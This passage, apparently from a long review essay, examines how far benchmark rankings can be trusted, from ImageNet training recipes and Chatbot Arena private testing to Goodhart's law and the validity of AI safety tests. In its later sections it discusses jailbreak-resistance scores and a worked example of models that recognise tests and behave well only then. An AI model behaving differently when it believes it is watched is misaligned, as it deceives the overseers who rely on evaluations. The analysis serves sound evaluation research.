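A gain of five points is enough to change how some later designs compare with ResNet-50. EfficientNet-B2 scored 80.1 percent with its original recipe, four points above the PyTorch version of ResNet-50. With the new recipe, both networks score 80.4. This comparison favours ResNet-50 because the team tuned the recipe for it. EfficientNet-B2 also still needs only about a quarter of the arithmetic per image. Even so, much of the published four-point gap came from the training recipe.

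A training recipe can suit one network design better than another, so using the same recipe for every network does not make the comparison fair. ResNet-50 beat DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, by 79.9 to 79.6 with a recipe tuned for ResNet-50, but lost by 79.2 to 80.4 with one tuned for DeiT-S. When each uses its own best recipe, DeiT-S leads by half a point. Training recipes can therefore reverse a ranking when two designs are close, or when one has had years more tuning than the other. Large differences are less likely to be reversed. For example, the five standard sizes of ResNet stayed in the same order under the old and new recipes.

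The improvement on ImageNet also carried over poorly to other datasets. ResNet-50 trained with the new recipe scored 4.3 points higher than the PyTorch version on ImageNet, but only 0 to 0.7 points higher after fine-tuning on five other image datasets. On two of the five, both versions were already near 98 percent, so there was little room to improve.

### A few datasets from a few institutions

If a top score counts only on a test that reviewers recognise, researchers have a reason to keep using the same datasets. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues looked for this reuse in Papers With Code, an online catalogue of machine learning papers and the datasets they use. Their main analysis covered 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as face recognition.

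Koch and colleagues measured how concentrated dataset use was within each task with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if all of a task's datasets get equal use and 1 if everyone uses the same one. The median task scored 0.60 in 2020, which is what a task with five datasets would score if one had 68 percent of the uses and the others had 8 percent each. After allowing for the size and age of each task, they estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.11 between 2015 and 2020. The rise was weaker in language processing, where the direction of the change depended on the statistical model.

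Across all tasks, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 dataset uses that could be traced to an institution. Datasets made for other tasks accounted for about 72 percent of use in the median computer vision task, compared with 27 percent in the median language processing task. Only 7.5 percent of papers on image generation used a dataset made for that purpose, and researchers in that area often used ImageNet.

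Koch and colleagues acknowledge good reasons for some of this. Researchers need shared datasets to compare methods, and few institutions can afford to build a large dataset or have access to medical records or logs from self-driving cars. Their figures show that use was concentrated, but not that the field would have done better with more variety. The risk is clearer in particular areas, such as face recognition, where four of the eight most used datasets had funding only from companies, the US military or the Chinese government. Such funders may care less about privacy than the people in the pictures do.

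### Did benchmarks narrow the field?

Koch and Peterson go further, arguing that benchmarking both made the rise of deep learning possible and reduced the field to a "monoculture" that builds ever larger networks. The first part of their argument fits the way AlexNet won over a sceptical field.

In the 1990s and 2000s, several families of methods competed, including decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks. Accuracy mattered most, but researchers also valued other qualities. Papers often included learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples and so show which methods learn well from little data. Tables of accuracy alone later replaced most of these plots. From 2013, publications on deep learning rose sharply while those on the other families stayed roughly level, so the other families' share of the fast-growing field shrank.

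Benchmarks alone can't explain why the field settled on one method, because it had used them for 25 years without doing so. Koch and Peterson accept this and also point to graphics processors, huge datasets and technology companies with the money to buy higher accuracy through more data and computing power. A scientist at Apple told them that this was the path of least resistance because it guaranteed an improvement, unlike trying for an intellectual breakthrough.

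A simpler explanation is that deep learning worked better on the tasks people cared about, so researchers would have moved to it under any system of rewards. We can't use publication counts to separate this from the effect of leaderboards. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht (a co-author of the ImageNetV2 study) compared deep learning to alchemy, because people could make it work without understanding why. Yann LeCun, who had developed neural networks since the 1980s, replied that sticking to methods with good theory behind them when others worked better was like looking for lost keys under a street light.

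LeCun's reply is convincing about methods that already work better, but it doesn't address those that might work better after ten years of development. AlexNet beat the other methods by ten points at its first ImageNet contest, but a leaderboard gives nobody a reason to keep working on an idea that starts ten points behind. If that happened, some good models were never developed and so never ranked, though this wouldn't make any published ranking wrong. Koch and Peterson themselves think we can't answer whether a monoculture produces knowledge better or worse than freer exploration does.

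### Can a dataset stand for general ability?

One justification for concentrating on ImageNet was that it measured progress in vision as a whole. Raji and colleagues reject this because a benchmark contains only a limited and somewhat arbitrary selection of things. They compare it to a museum in a Sesame Street book that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. Grover visits and finds an odd assortment of rooms, including one just for carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

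"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" (Raji et al., 2021) questions the construct validity of general benchmarks such as ImageNet, meaning how well they measure what they are said to measure. A dataset is finite and reflects a particular time, place and set of choices. "Visual understanding" has no such limits, so no dataset can represent it, however many pictures it contains.

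Critics also object to how people chose the benchmarks' contents. ImageNet's categories came from WordNet, which linguists had built for other purposes, and not from a theory of vision, as one would expect in a test of general vision. About 45 percent of the images in the 2011 version came from the United States and about 1 percent each from China and India. For GLUE, a well-known test of "general language understanding", the builders asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and narrowed them down largely by practical criteria such as licences and file formats.

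An average over such a collection is also hard to interpret. Raji and colleagues cite Kiri Wagstaff's example of two classic datasets, one of irises and one of mushrooms. An accuracy of 80 percent may be enough for identifying an iris, but not for deciding whether to eat a mushroom.

Some critics want benchmarks to be used for specific, well-defined tasks. For broader questions, they want other methods, such as audits, error analysis and test items that experts design to probe a particular weakness.

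Nobody should read a benchmark score as general ability without further evidence. Such evidence is possible, because some tests predict a lot even though every test is finite. ImageNet accuracy predicted how networks ranked on ImageNot and on a dozen sets of web pictures, but it was almost no help in predicting which recent network would do best on retinal scans. Researchers have to measure how far a score generalises for each new use.

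### Hardt's defence of competition

Moritz Hardt, who worked on both the Ladder and ImageNot, accepts most of these objections but still defends benchmarks. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems announcing the book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025), Hardt lists the standard complaints about narrow goals, gaming, bias and exploited workers and agrees that all of them are true. Hardt also writes that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." According to statistical theory, the test sets should have stayed locked away, but competition on public test sets drove a decade of real progress.

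Hardt's explanation is that the useful product of a benchmark is its ranking of models, and people have looked at accuracy instead. A model's accuracy changes from one dataset to the next, even between similar ones, but the order of the models usually stays the same.

The best way to build a benchmark depends on whether it is meant to rank models or to measure their true accuracy. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a result from Hardt's group that when annotators are unreliable, it is best to collect only one label per example for comparing models. Presumably the money saved on repeated labels buys more examples, which matters more for a ranking.

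The ImageNet evidence mostly supports Hardt, as long as all the models were trained on the same images and so had the same chance to learn the label errors.

### Language models that prepared for the test

Language models don't meet that condition. Their developers train them on huge amounts of web text, and outsiders rarely know what it includes. Hardt's essay compares them to two students, the weaker of whom has crammed for the exam. Developers can prepare a model without cheating by training it on thousands of similar questions but none from the test. It may then outrank a better model whose developers did not prepare it. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Hardt called such preparation "training on the test task" in a 2024 paper.

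Their group's remedy is to give every model the same preparation by fine-tuning each one on the same practice examples before the test. Someone choosing a base for further development would want the resulting ranking. For someone who will use a model as it comes, the developer's preparation is part of the product, as long as it helps with the user's own tasks and not just with the test's format.

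Another change is that language model benchmarks often combine many tasks into one ranking. Hardt treats each task as a voter ranking the models. It is a known problem in voting theory that candidates with no chance of winning can affect who wins, and the same can happen here. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks, B beats A on a third, and the benchmark averages their ranks. A's ranks are 1, 1 and 2, and B's are 2, 2 and 1, so A comes first. If two weak models are added that come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third, A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4. B now comes first, though neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can reorder the top contenders. The more the tasks differ, the more sensitive the ranking becomes to such irrelevant changes.

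### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, has no fixed questions to prepare for. Anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores, on a scale where

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_j − s_i)/400)),

and s_i and s_j are the two models' scores. A lead of 50 points means winning about 57 percent of the time.

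*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million Chatbot Arena contests and 243 models. The study found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten in the same period. The study found none from academic labs.

Each score is estimated from a limited number of votes, so it depends partly on luck, and the highest of several scores tends to be an overestimate. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The margins of error were about 20 points and overlapped in both cases, so the gaps could easily be chance.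 But a company that can hide its lower score benefits from chance every time. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain in its simulations, about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

This inflation distorts the ranking because the companies had unequal numbers of tries. If the numbers had been equal, most of it would have raised every company's score by a similar amount. In one of the simulations, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one.

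A company that enters more versions in the Arena also collects more users' prompts, which it can train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about 20 percent of the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 30 percent. When they raised the Arena's share of a model's fine-tuning data from 0 to 70 percent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The model improved little on other tasks, so the Arena data mostly prepared it for the test.

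The Arena's operators rejected the findings, replying that if private testing helps companies fit their models to millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing", according to The Decoder. That would be a fair defence if votes depended only on how useful an answer was, but Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, notes that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do better. The defence also doesn't justify publishing a score that is partly due to luck. Collecting fresh votes on the chosen version would remove the part due to luck. Singh and colleagues go further, proposing that the Arena publish every score and limit each company to about three private versions at a time.

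The operators also objected that open models made up 40.9 percent of the Arena, not under 9 percent as the paper reported. The figures differ largely because the paper's counts only fully open-source models. Adding models with downloadable weights brings its total to 38.6 percent. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their motives.

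### When the best models reach the ceiling

A benchmark also stops ranking the best models reliably once they get nearly everything right, though it can still separate strong models from weak ones. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem, known as saturation. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 95 and 96 percent, and a benchmark tests them on 500 questions. If their mistakes are unrelated, the worse model will score higher about one time in five. Wrong labels add to the problem, as they did on ImageNet once EVA-02 neared the limit of the old labels.

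Hardt warns that people are running out of ways to test models that know more than they do, which limits the obvious response of writing harder questions. Models can grade one another, but they are biased in their own favour. Statisticians can correct some of this bias with a small number of human judgements. When the model under test is at least as good as the judge, however, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgements would. Another response is a dynamic benchmark, to which people keep adding examples that the current models get wrong. Hardt's group proved that progress on dynamic benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

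## Which forms of Goodhart's law apply to alignment tests

Developers now test language models for safety as well as ability, measuring, for example, how often a model refuses dangerous requests or deceives the user. Goodhart's law predicts trouble for such tests, but it also predicted trouble for ImageNet, whose ranking of models held up almost entirely. Whether alignment tests will hold up as well depends on which kind of failure they are prone to. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four forms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In each, people can't observe their goal G directly, so they try to raise a measure M instead, and the link between G and M weakens.

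### Regressional: high scores include luck

A test score is partly quality and partly error. People who pick the models with the highest scores select for both, so the winners are usually less good than they look. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as M = G + ε, where ε is normally distributed noise. If G is also normal and independent of the noise, the expected quality of a model that scores m follows from a formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao and colleagues, 2022):

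E[G | M = m] = E[G] + (m − E[G] − E[ε]) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ε)).

The fraction at the end is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between models. If quality and error both average zero and have the same variance, the fraction is one half. A model that scores 3 then has an expected quality of 1.5, and the other 1.5 is expected error. A model that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1, so the higher scorer is still the better choice. But if both variances are 1, it is the better model only about 69 percent of the time.

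This effect was tiny for the ImageNet ranking as a whole. With 50,000 images, chance moves a score by about 0.2 points. Even if the models' true accuracies had a standard deviation of only five points, the fraction would be 0.998. Luck mattered more in choices between near-identical models. When Wightman and colleagues trained one network 100 times, the best run beat the average by a quarter of a point.

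The best-documented regressional effect in the ImageNet story involves the selection of images, not models. Engstrom and colleagues showed that the photographs in ImageNetV2 had been chosen by noisy votes and were therefore worse than those votes suggested. This misled the people checking the benchmark rather than those competing on it.

A small safety test could come close to the equal-variance example. If the leading models average 95 percent on 500 prompts, chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about one point. If the models' true rates have a similar standard deviation, a model that scores 98 percent would probably get about 96.5 on new prompts.

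*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest form to beat, because anyone who knows the size of the noise in a score can correct for it with Bayes' rule. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that Goodhart's original law doesn't seem to be about this form. That seems right, because Goodhart described a regularity that collapses, and noise leaves the regularity intact, so the score only needs to be discounted.

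The discount relies on very large errors being very rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied cases where they are not. When errors were normally distributed, they found only a weak form of the law. But if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the highest scores go mostly to models with enormous errors. M and G are then negatively correlated among the top scorers, so a higher score there tends to mean a worse model.

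*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that this harmful regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Human preferences have many dimensions that a training objective leaves out, so the error has many ways to grow. Nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can measure the error's tail or predict when further optimisation will become harmful. The paper concludes that developers need to limit how hard they optimise. The uncertainty is real, but the theorems cover specific families of distributions and don't show which one a given test resembles. On ImageNet, where people could measure the error by relabeling the images, the best model on the old labels was also the best on the new ones.

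### Extremal: the old relationship stops holding

When people push a measure to unusual values, its relationship with the goal can differ from the one they observed before. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this happens. People may have learned an approximation that works only in the range they observed, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the relationship itself may change at some point, as when a wind gauge starts to read too low in winds stronger than it was built to measure.

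Gao and colleagues give an example from language models. A reward model learns from people's judgements to score another model's answers. If longer answers were always better in its training data, it will keep rewarding length even after longer answers stop being better.

Beyer and colleagues reported the nearest ImageNet finding. Among stronger models, gains in accuracy on the old labels brought smaller gains on better labels. The match is loose because some flattening was to be expected anyway and accuracy on the better labels never fell.

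ImageNet scores may soon diverge more sharply from actual accuracy. According to ReImageNet's labels, the best models have almost reached the point where they can raise their scores on the original labels only by repeating those labels' errors.

*Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failure is harder to foresee because data from the ordinary range may give no sign that the measure will stop tracking its target outside that range. For instance, a refusal test might track safety well among chatbots that can only answer questions, but badly among agents that can act on a company's network for days.

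### Causal: raising the score by another route

Regressional and extremal failures can happen when people only choose among existing models. Causal Goodhart requires an intervention that raises the measure without advancing the goal. The crudest example in Manheim and Garrabrant's paper is a teacher who changes students' grades. Answer length can fail this way as a measure of quality. The two are correlated because informative answers tend to be longer and better, but padding an answer makes it longer without making it more informative.

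Labelling bias on ImageNet partly fits Goodhart's law, because it raised models' scores without making them better at recognising objects. But nobody set out to exploit the bias; models learned it through ordinary training on labels produced the same way as the test labels. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) also found that models got part of their accuracy from features specific to ImageNet that people don't notice. Yet the more accurate models made mistakes that were more like people's, so higher scores still reflected progress towards the goal.

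Training recipes are a better example. Wightman and colleagues' new recipe for ResNet-50 raised accuracy much more on ImageNet than on other datasets, even though networks that did better on ImageNet had usually also done better after fine-tuning on other datasets. Similarly, a developer could train a model on prompts written in the style of a refusal test and raise its score on that test much more than its performance on other prompts.

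### Adversarial: somebody games the measure

The fourth form requires an agent with its own goals. An agent that knows how others will select may act beforehand to exploit their method. An agent may also respond to an incentive that others created, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

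Baidu's 200 submissions to the ImageNet server were a cobra effect, because the prestige of the record gave the team a reason to break the rules. The agents were people, and their networks had no part in the scheme. This is an important difference from alignment tests, where the model itself may be the agent.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the adversarial category is too broad to be of much use. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves note that an adversary works through the other three mechanisms, so the category describes who causes the failure more than how it happens. Such a broad category can hide the fact that different cases need different remedies. The ImageNet organisers could deal with Baidu by suspending it for a year, but limits on submissions don't stop a model from concealing how it would behave.

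### How far to trust the matches

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn that the four forms are "candidate analogues, not diagnoses". Several mechanisms could produce symptoms such as scores bunched near the top or scores that change with the wording of a prompt. Evidence is stronger if it links the symptom to repeated selection of models, and stronger again if it comes from an experiment that changes the selection or training and measures both the score and the goal. The strongest evidence also explains how the change works and rules out other explanations. Ulurmak and Kurban would allow causal claims only for the two strongest kinds of evidence.

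By this standard, some of the matches between ImageNet findings and forms of Goodhart's law are better supported than others. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the selection with fewer votes, and Wightman and colleagues changed the training recipe, so both ran experiments. The flattening slope that Beyer and colleagues found is only an association.

Ulurmak and Kurban call the whole idea a testable analogy when applied to language model benchmarks, and they describe results that would count against it. For example, a claim that a score no longer tracks ability would lose support if the gains also appeared on hidden questions, when the test was given in other ways, and on outside tasks.

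### Would alignment rankings survive as ImageNet's did?

ImageNet's rankings survived years of exposure to the same mechanisms, but this does not establish that alignment rankings will survive too. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, calls the ImageNetV2 result "a proof of possibility, not a theorem about benchmarks". ImageNetV2 tested the rankings only on a new, harder set of examples of the same task. Applying the result to alignment tests also requires assuming that they resemble ImageNet in several other ways, and at least four of these assumptions are doubtful.

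First, ImageNet had one main score, while safety suites report many, and these can rank models differently. Ulurmak and Kurban compiled results for ten models on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.3 tied for first with 0.95 at resisting a single jailbreak attempt (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training), while Llama 4 came sixth with 0.84. Against 100 attempts, Llama 4 came first with 0.52, ahead of GPT-5.3 with 0.40 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 0.37.

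The survey estimated eight of the ten 100-attempt figures indirectly, so they are not a sound basis for choosing a model. They still illustrate that the question of which model is safest may have no answer until someone decides how to weigh the scores. Allouah and Duchi proved that using many criteria also weakens the protection against reuse that a single score provides.

The second assumption is that ranking models is enough. Researchers used ImageNet to decide which of two designs to develop further, so they only needed to know which was better. A decision to release a model depends on how safe it is in absolute terms, because the safest of ten models may still be too dangerous. Koyejo compares the first use to a compass and the second to a certificate. In interviews that Koyejo cites, practitioners in every setting used benchmarks to compare models, but those in product and policy work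 often judged the benchmarks inadequate for real decisions.

Recht and colleagues showed with ImageNetV2 that ImageNet scores predict models' ranking on new images well but their accuracy poorly. In safety tests, even a small drop in score can matter a lot. Suppose a new set of dangerous requests is harder than the old one by the same amount as ImageNetV2 was harder than ImageNet, under the simple model of difficulty that fits those results. A model that refused 99 percent of the old requests would refuse about 97.6 percent of the new ones. The ranking of models would stay the same, but the failure rate would more than double.

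Koyejo adds that the two uses put different people at risk. A research team that misreads a benchmark wastes a training run. When an unsafe model passes a release test, the harm usually falls on people who had no part in the testing. A company can run a small trial before it commits, but a regulator often has to rely on evidence gathered beforehand from developers, who have a strong incentive to optimise for the rule's threshold. Koyejo thinks the main danger is that people take a number produced for the first use and rely on it for the second.

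Third, ImageNet's networks could not react to being tested. A trained classifier gives the same answer to the same photograph whether or not the answer is scored, but a language model can detect clues that a prompt comes from a test. Researchers have measured this ability in current models.

If every model recognised tests equally well, all the scores would be too good, but the ranking might still be correct. Differences in recognition can reverse the ranking. Suppose model A does something harmful in 4 percent of real situations and model B in 2 percent. A recognises 80 percent of tests and B recognises 20 percent, and both behave perfectly whenever they recognise one. A then fails 0.8 percent of the tests and B fails 1.6 percent, so A appears to be half as harmful as B when it is actually twice as harmful. Adding more prompts of the same kind would reduce the random error in these failure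 rates without correcting the ranking.

The last assumption is that people can find out the right answer. When a model and an ImageNet label disagreed, Beyer and colleagues could ask people to look at the picture, and people sided with recent models more often than with the labels. This check had limits even for photographs. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, people without special training could not, on average, tell the best models' predictions from the official labels. But a more careful annotator could still examine the picture.

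Good intentions are harder to check because an honest model and one pretending to be honest can give the same answer. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A second camera angle would have shown that it wasn't. There may be no comparable way to check what a language model would do if it thought nobody was watching.

A person can check some of the things alignment tests measure, such as whether an agent deleted a file or stated something false. Checking is harder when a test is supposed to predict behaviour in situations the testers can't create.

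None of this means that alignment rankings are wrong. It means that ImageNet's record is weak evidence that they are right.

### The case for shared safety tests

Alignment also has advantages that computer vision lacked. It has no single exemplar like AlexNet on ImageNet that everyone copies. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, and researchers also look for problems by attacking models directly or studying their internal workings. If one test rewards the wrong thing, another may reveal it, but only if the tests fail in different ways. ImageNetV2 could not expose labelling bias because its builders had copied ImageNet's procedure, and 210 tests made of similar written prompts could also share a weakness.

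The tests are also newer, and writing new prompts is easier than photographing and labelling new objects. A safety team can replace its questions every few months, while vision researchers still use the labels from 2012. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that replacement has drawbacks. Scores from different years become hard to compare unless some questions stay the same, and outsiders can't inspect questions that remain secret. New questions also mainly address reuse, which did ImageNet little harm. They don't help if the test measures the wrong thing or if models can still recognise it as a test.

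A third argument is that a young field cannot make progress without shared tests. In 2022, when safety benchmarks were still rare, their supporters argued that good ones would show which lines of work were succeeding, give auditors and regulators something to apply, and give researchers a professional reason to work on safety. They had China particularly in mind, because competition for a high score crosses borders more easily than political appeals do.

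These supporters knew that a bad test could backfire. An honesty benchmark that catches only obvious lies may favour models that are good at hiding dishonesty. They still preferred flawed benchmarks to none, partly because a published test is easier to criticise than a vague "best practice". They also advised builders to name a test after the narrow property it measures, such as honesty or robustness, and almost never to call it a test of "safety".

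Safety benchmarks are no longer rare, but Ulurmak and Kurban found no common set of safety tests that developers apply consistently to the leading models. Companies choose their own attacks, number of attempts and judges, so it is often impossible to tell whose model is safer. This variety keeps alignment research from depending on one flawed test, but it also prevents the kind of comparisons that ImageNet made possible in computer vision.

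The case for a common test is therefore strong in research, where a rough guide to which methods work better is useful and mistakes are usually recoverable. It is weaker in audits and regulation, where a flawed test can be worse than none because a passing score may persuade people to release a model they would otherwise have held back.

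## Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

The doubts that Raji and colleagues raised about ImageNet's construct validity also apply to safety tests, since a good score is reassuring only if the test measures safety. The problem is harder for safety tests because people disagree far more about what counts as "truthful" or "harmless" than about what counts as a school bus.

### A truthfulness quiz with clues in the answers

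*TruthfulQA* (2021), by Lin, Hilton and Evans, contains 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and politics that some people get wrong because of common misconceptions. A model trained on web text may repeat those misconceptions. The best model they tested answered 58 percent truthfully, compared with 94 percent for people, and the largest models generally did worst.

Models originally answered TruthfulQA's questions in their own words, but many researchers used a multiple-choice version with one true answer and four or five false ones. Some of the false answers imply others, so a test-taker can rule them out by logic. For example, "Yes, Jesus turned water into wine" can't be the only correct option, because it would make "Yes, water can be turned into wine" correct too. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), calculated in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that tricks like this could in theory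 reach 79.6 percent accuracy with the question hidden. A program that used a language model to apply them got 66.6 percent.

*New improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, a response from TruthfulQA's creators, introduced a version with only two options per question. It argued that models had probably not been using clues in the old version's extra options, because nearly all models scored higher on the new version. If those clues had been useful, the old version should have been easier. This is weak evidence, since a random guess is right half the time with two options but less than a quarter of the time with five or six. Scores could therefore rise even if models had used some of the clues.

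The two-option version also contains clues to the right answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) gave a simple statistical classifier six features of each answer's wording, such as length, number of negations and amount of hedging. Without seeing the questions, the classifier separated true answers from false ones with 68.9 percent accuracy, against 50 percent for guessing. Negation was the most informative feature. According to the project's web page, 25 percent of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6 percent of the false ones. In a test about misconceptions the truth is often "no", so a model with a habit of answering "no" would look more truthful than it was.

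Other tests contain stronger clues to the correct answer. In HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot made-up answers, the made-up answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones average 2.3.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that a shortcut can exist without models using it. To remove the clues from TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues dropped the question pairs that contributed most to the pattern, which left 476 of 790. The classifier's accuracy fell to 52 percent, but 14 language models still ranked in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.915. Some of that agreement is automatic because the smaller set is part of the larger one, but the clues probably distorted comparisons among these models only a little.

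### Safety scores that follow general ability

A test without such clues may still measure something other than safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether models with high safety scores were simply the more capable ones. They used 26 chat models and 12 tests of general ability, covering things like mathematics, medical questions and common sense, and proceeded in three steps:

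1. They rescaled the scores on each ability test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. They found the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most between models, which statisticians call the first principal component. Model i's ability score is Σ_j w_j z_ij, where z_ij is its rescaled score on test j and w_j is that test's weight.
3. They ranked the models by ability and by each safety test, with a higher score always meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. It is 100 percent if the orders are identical and −100 percent if one is the reverse of the other.

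The ability score accounted for 71 percent of the variation across the 12 tests, so models that did well on one usually did well on the others. The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 40 percent as low.

| Safety test | What it covers | Correlation with ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
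| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safety training | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
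| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge that could help build weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely correlated with models' general capabilities. Most of these scores also rose with the computing power used in training, so a developer could raise them by building a larger model and then present the result as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

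A test's subject was a poor guide to how its scores correlated with ability. BBQ, a test of social bias, asks questions about people from different groups, each based on a short text. When the text contained the answer, scores correlated with ability at 76.8 percent. When it did not, and the right response was that nobody could tell, the correlation was −37.3 percent.

The scoring rule can matter just as much. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time when it reports 70 percent confidence. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, which for a model's chosen answers comes to

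Brier score = E[(p − c)²] + E[p(1 − p)],

where c is the stated confidence, p is the share of answers at that confidence that are right, and E is the average over answers. Only the first term measures calibration. Suppose one model is right 90 percent of the time and always reports 90 percent confidence, while another is right 60 percent of the time and always reports 60 percent. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, and lower is supposed to be better. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5 percent with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure based on the first term alone.

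### When safety ought to improve with ability

TruthfulQA's creators replied to Ren and colleagues that some correlation between truthfulness and ability is to be expected, because a model can't correct a misconception without knowing the facts. They argue that a score depends on both knowledge and a "truthful orientation", which developers can train. If every developer trained it equally well, the remaining differences between models would come mostly from knowledge, and scores would correlate strongly with ability even though training had made every model more truthful. They add that chat models, which have had such training, do much better on TruthfulQA than models of similar ability that haven't, so scores must depend on something besides ability.

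Ren and colleagues accept that a test closely tied to ability may capture a real safety property, but argue that such a property will probably improve as models get larger, so safety researchers should work on problems that won't go away by themselves. This is sensible advice for choosing research problems, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to release a model, who needs to know how truthful the model is, regardless of what made it so.

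It also assumes that the link will last. In 2021 the largest models were the least truthful on TruthfulQA, but by 2024 the more capable models did better.

A safety benchmark's correlation with capability shows whether developers can raise their score just by making models more capable, but not whether the benchmark is valid. WMDP correlates with capability about as strongly as ETHICS does, but negatively. It still gives developers a useful incentive, because they can't improve their score by building a bigger model. A benchmark that doesn't correlate with capability may measure nothing of interest, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge.

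### Tests that share a name but not a ranking

If two tests measure the same property, they should rank models in a similar order and agree less with tests of other properties. Psychologists call these requirements convergent and discriminant validity. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied both requirements to 56 tests, 39 of them about safety, using results from 53 models. They grouped the tests by what each was supposed to measure. Before comparing rankings, they dropped four tests on which the models barely differed and four on which the answer format had distorted the results.

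Tests labelled as measuring the same ability ranked the models fairly consistently, but tests labelled as measuring the same safety property often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs of tests had correlations that were near zero or negative. Two tests of how well models refuse dangerous requests could therefore rank the same two models in opposite orders. In computer vision, by contrast, network designs ranked the same on ImageNet and the very different ImageNot.

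Some of the agreement that did exist came from how the tests were built. In an analysis of tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted agreement twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Tests in which another language model graded free-form answers tended to rank models alike, regardless of the tests' subjects. Similarly, BBQ's gender section agreed more with its race section than with other tests of gender bias.

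BBQ accuracy was also more closely related to reasoning tests than to other bias tests. One of its questions mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right response is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report for a new model.

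Their results support "Safetywashing" on the main point. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to ability tests than to other tests with the same label, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

Weak agreement doesn't prove that the tests are bad. "Refusal" may cover several behaviours, and Desai and colleagues had to group the tests themselves because the original papers often described their aims vaguely. A good measure can also combine things that need not be correlated, as the Apgar score does with five signs of a newborn's health. But if "bias" covers several properties, a good result on one bias test gives little reason to expect a good result on another.

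### What two reviews of benchmarks counted

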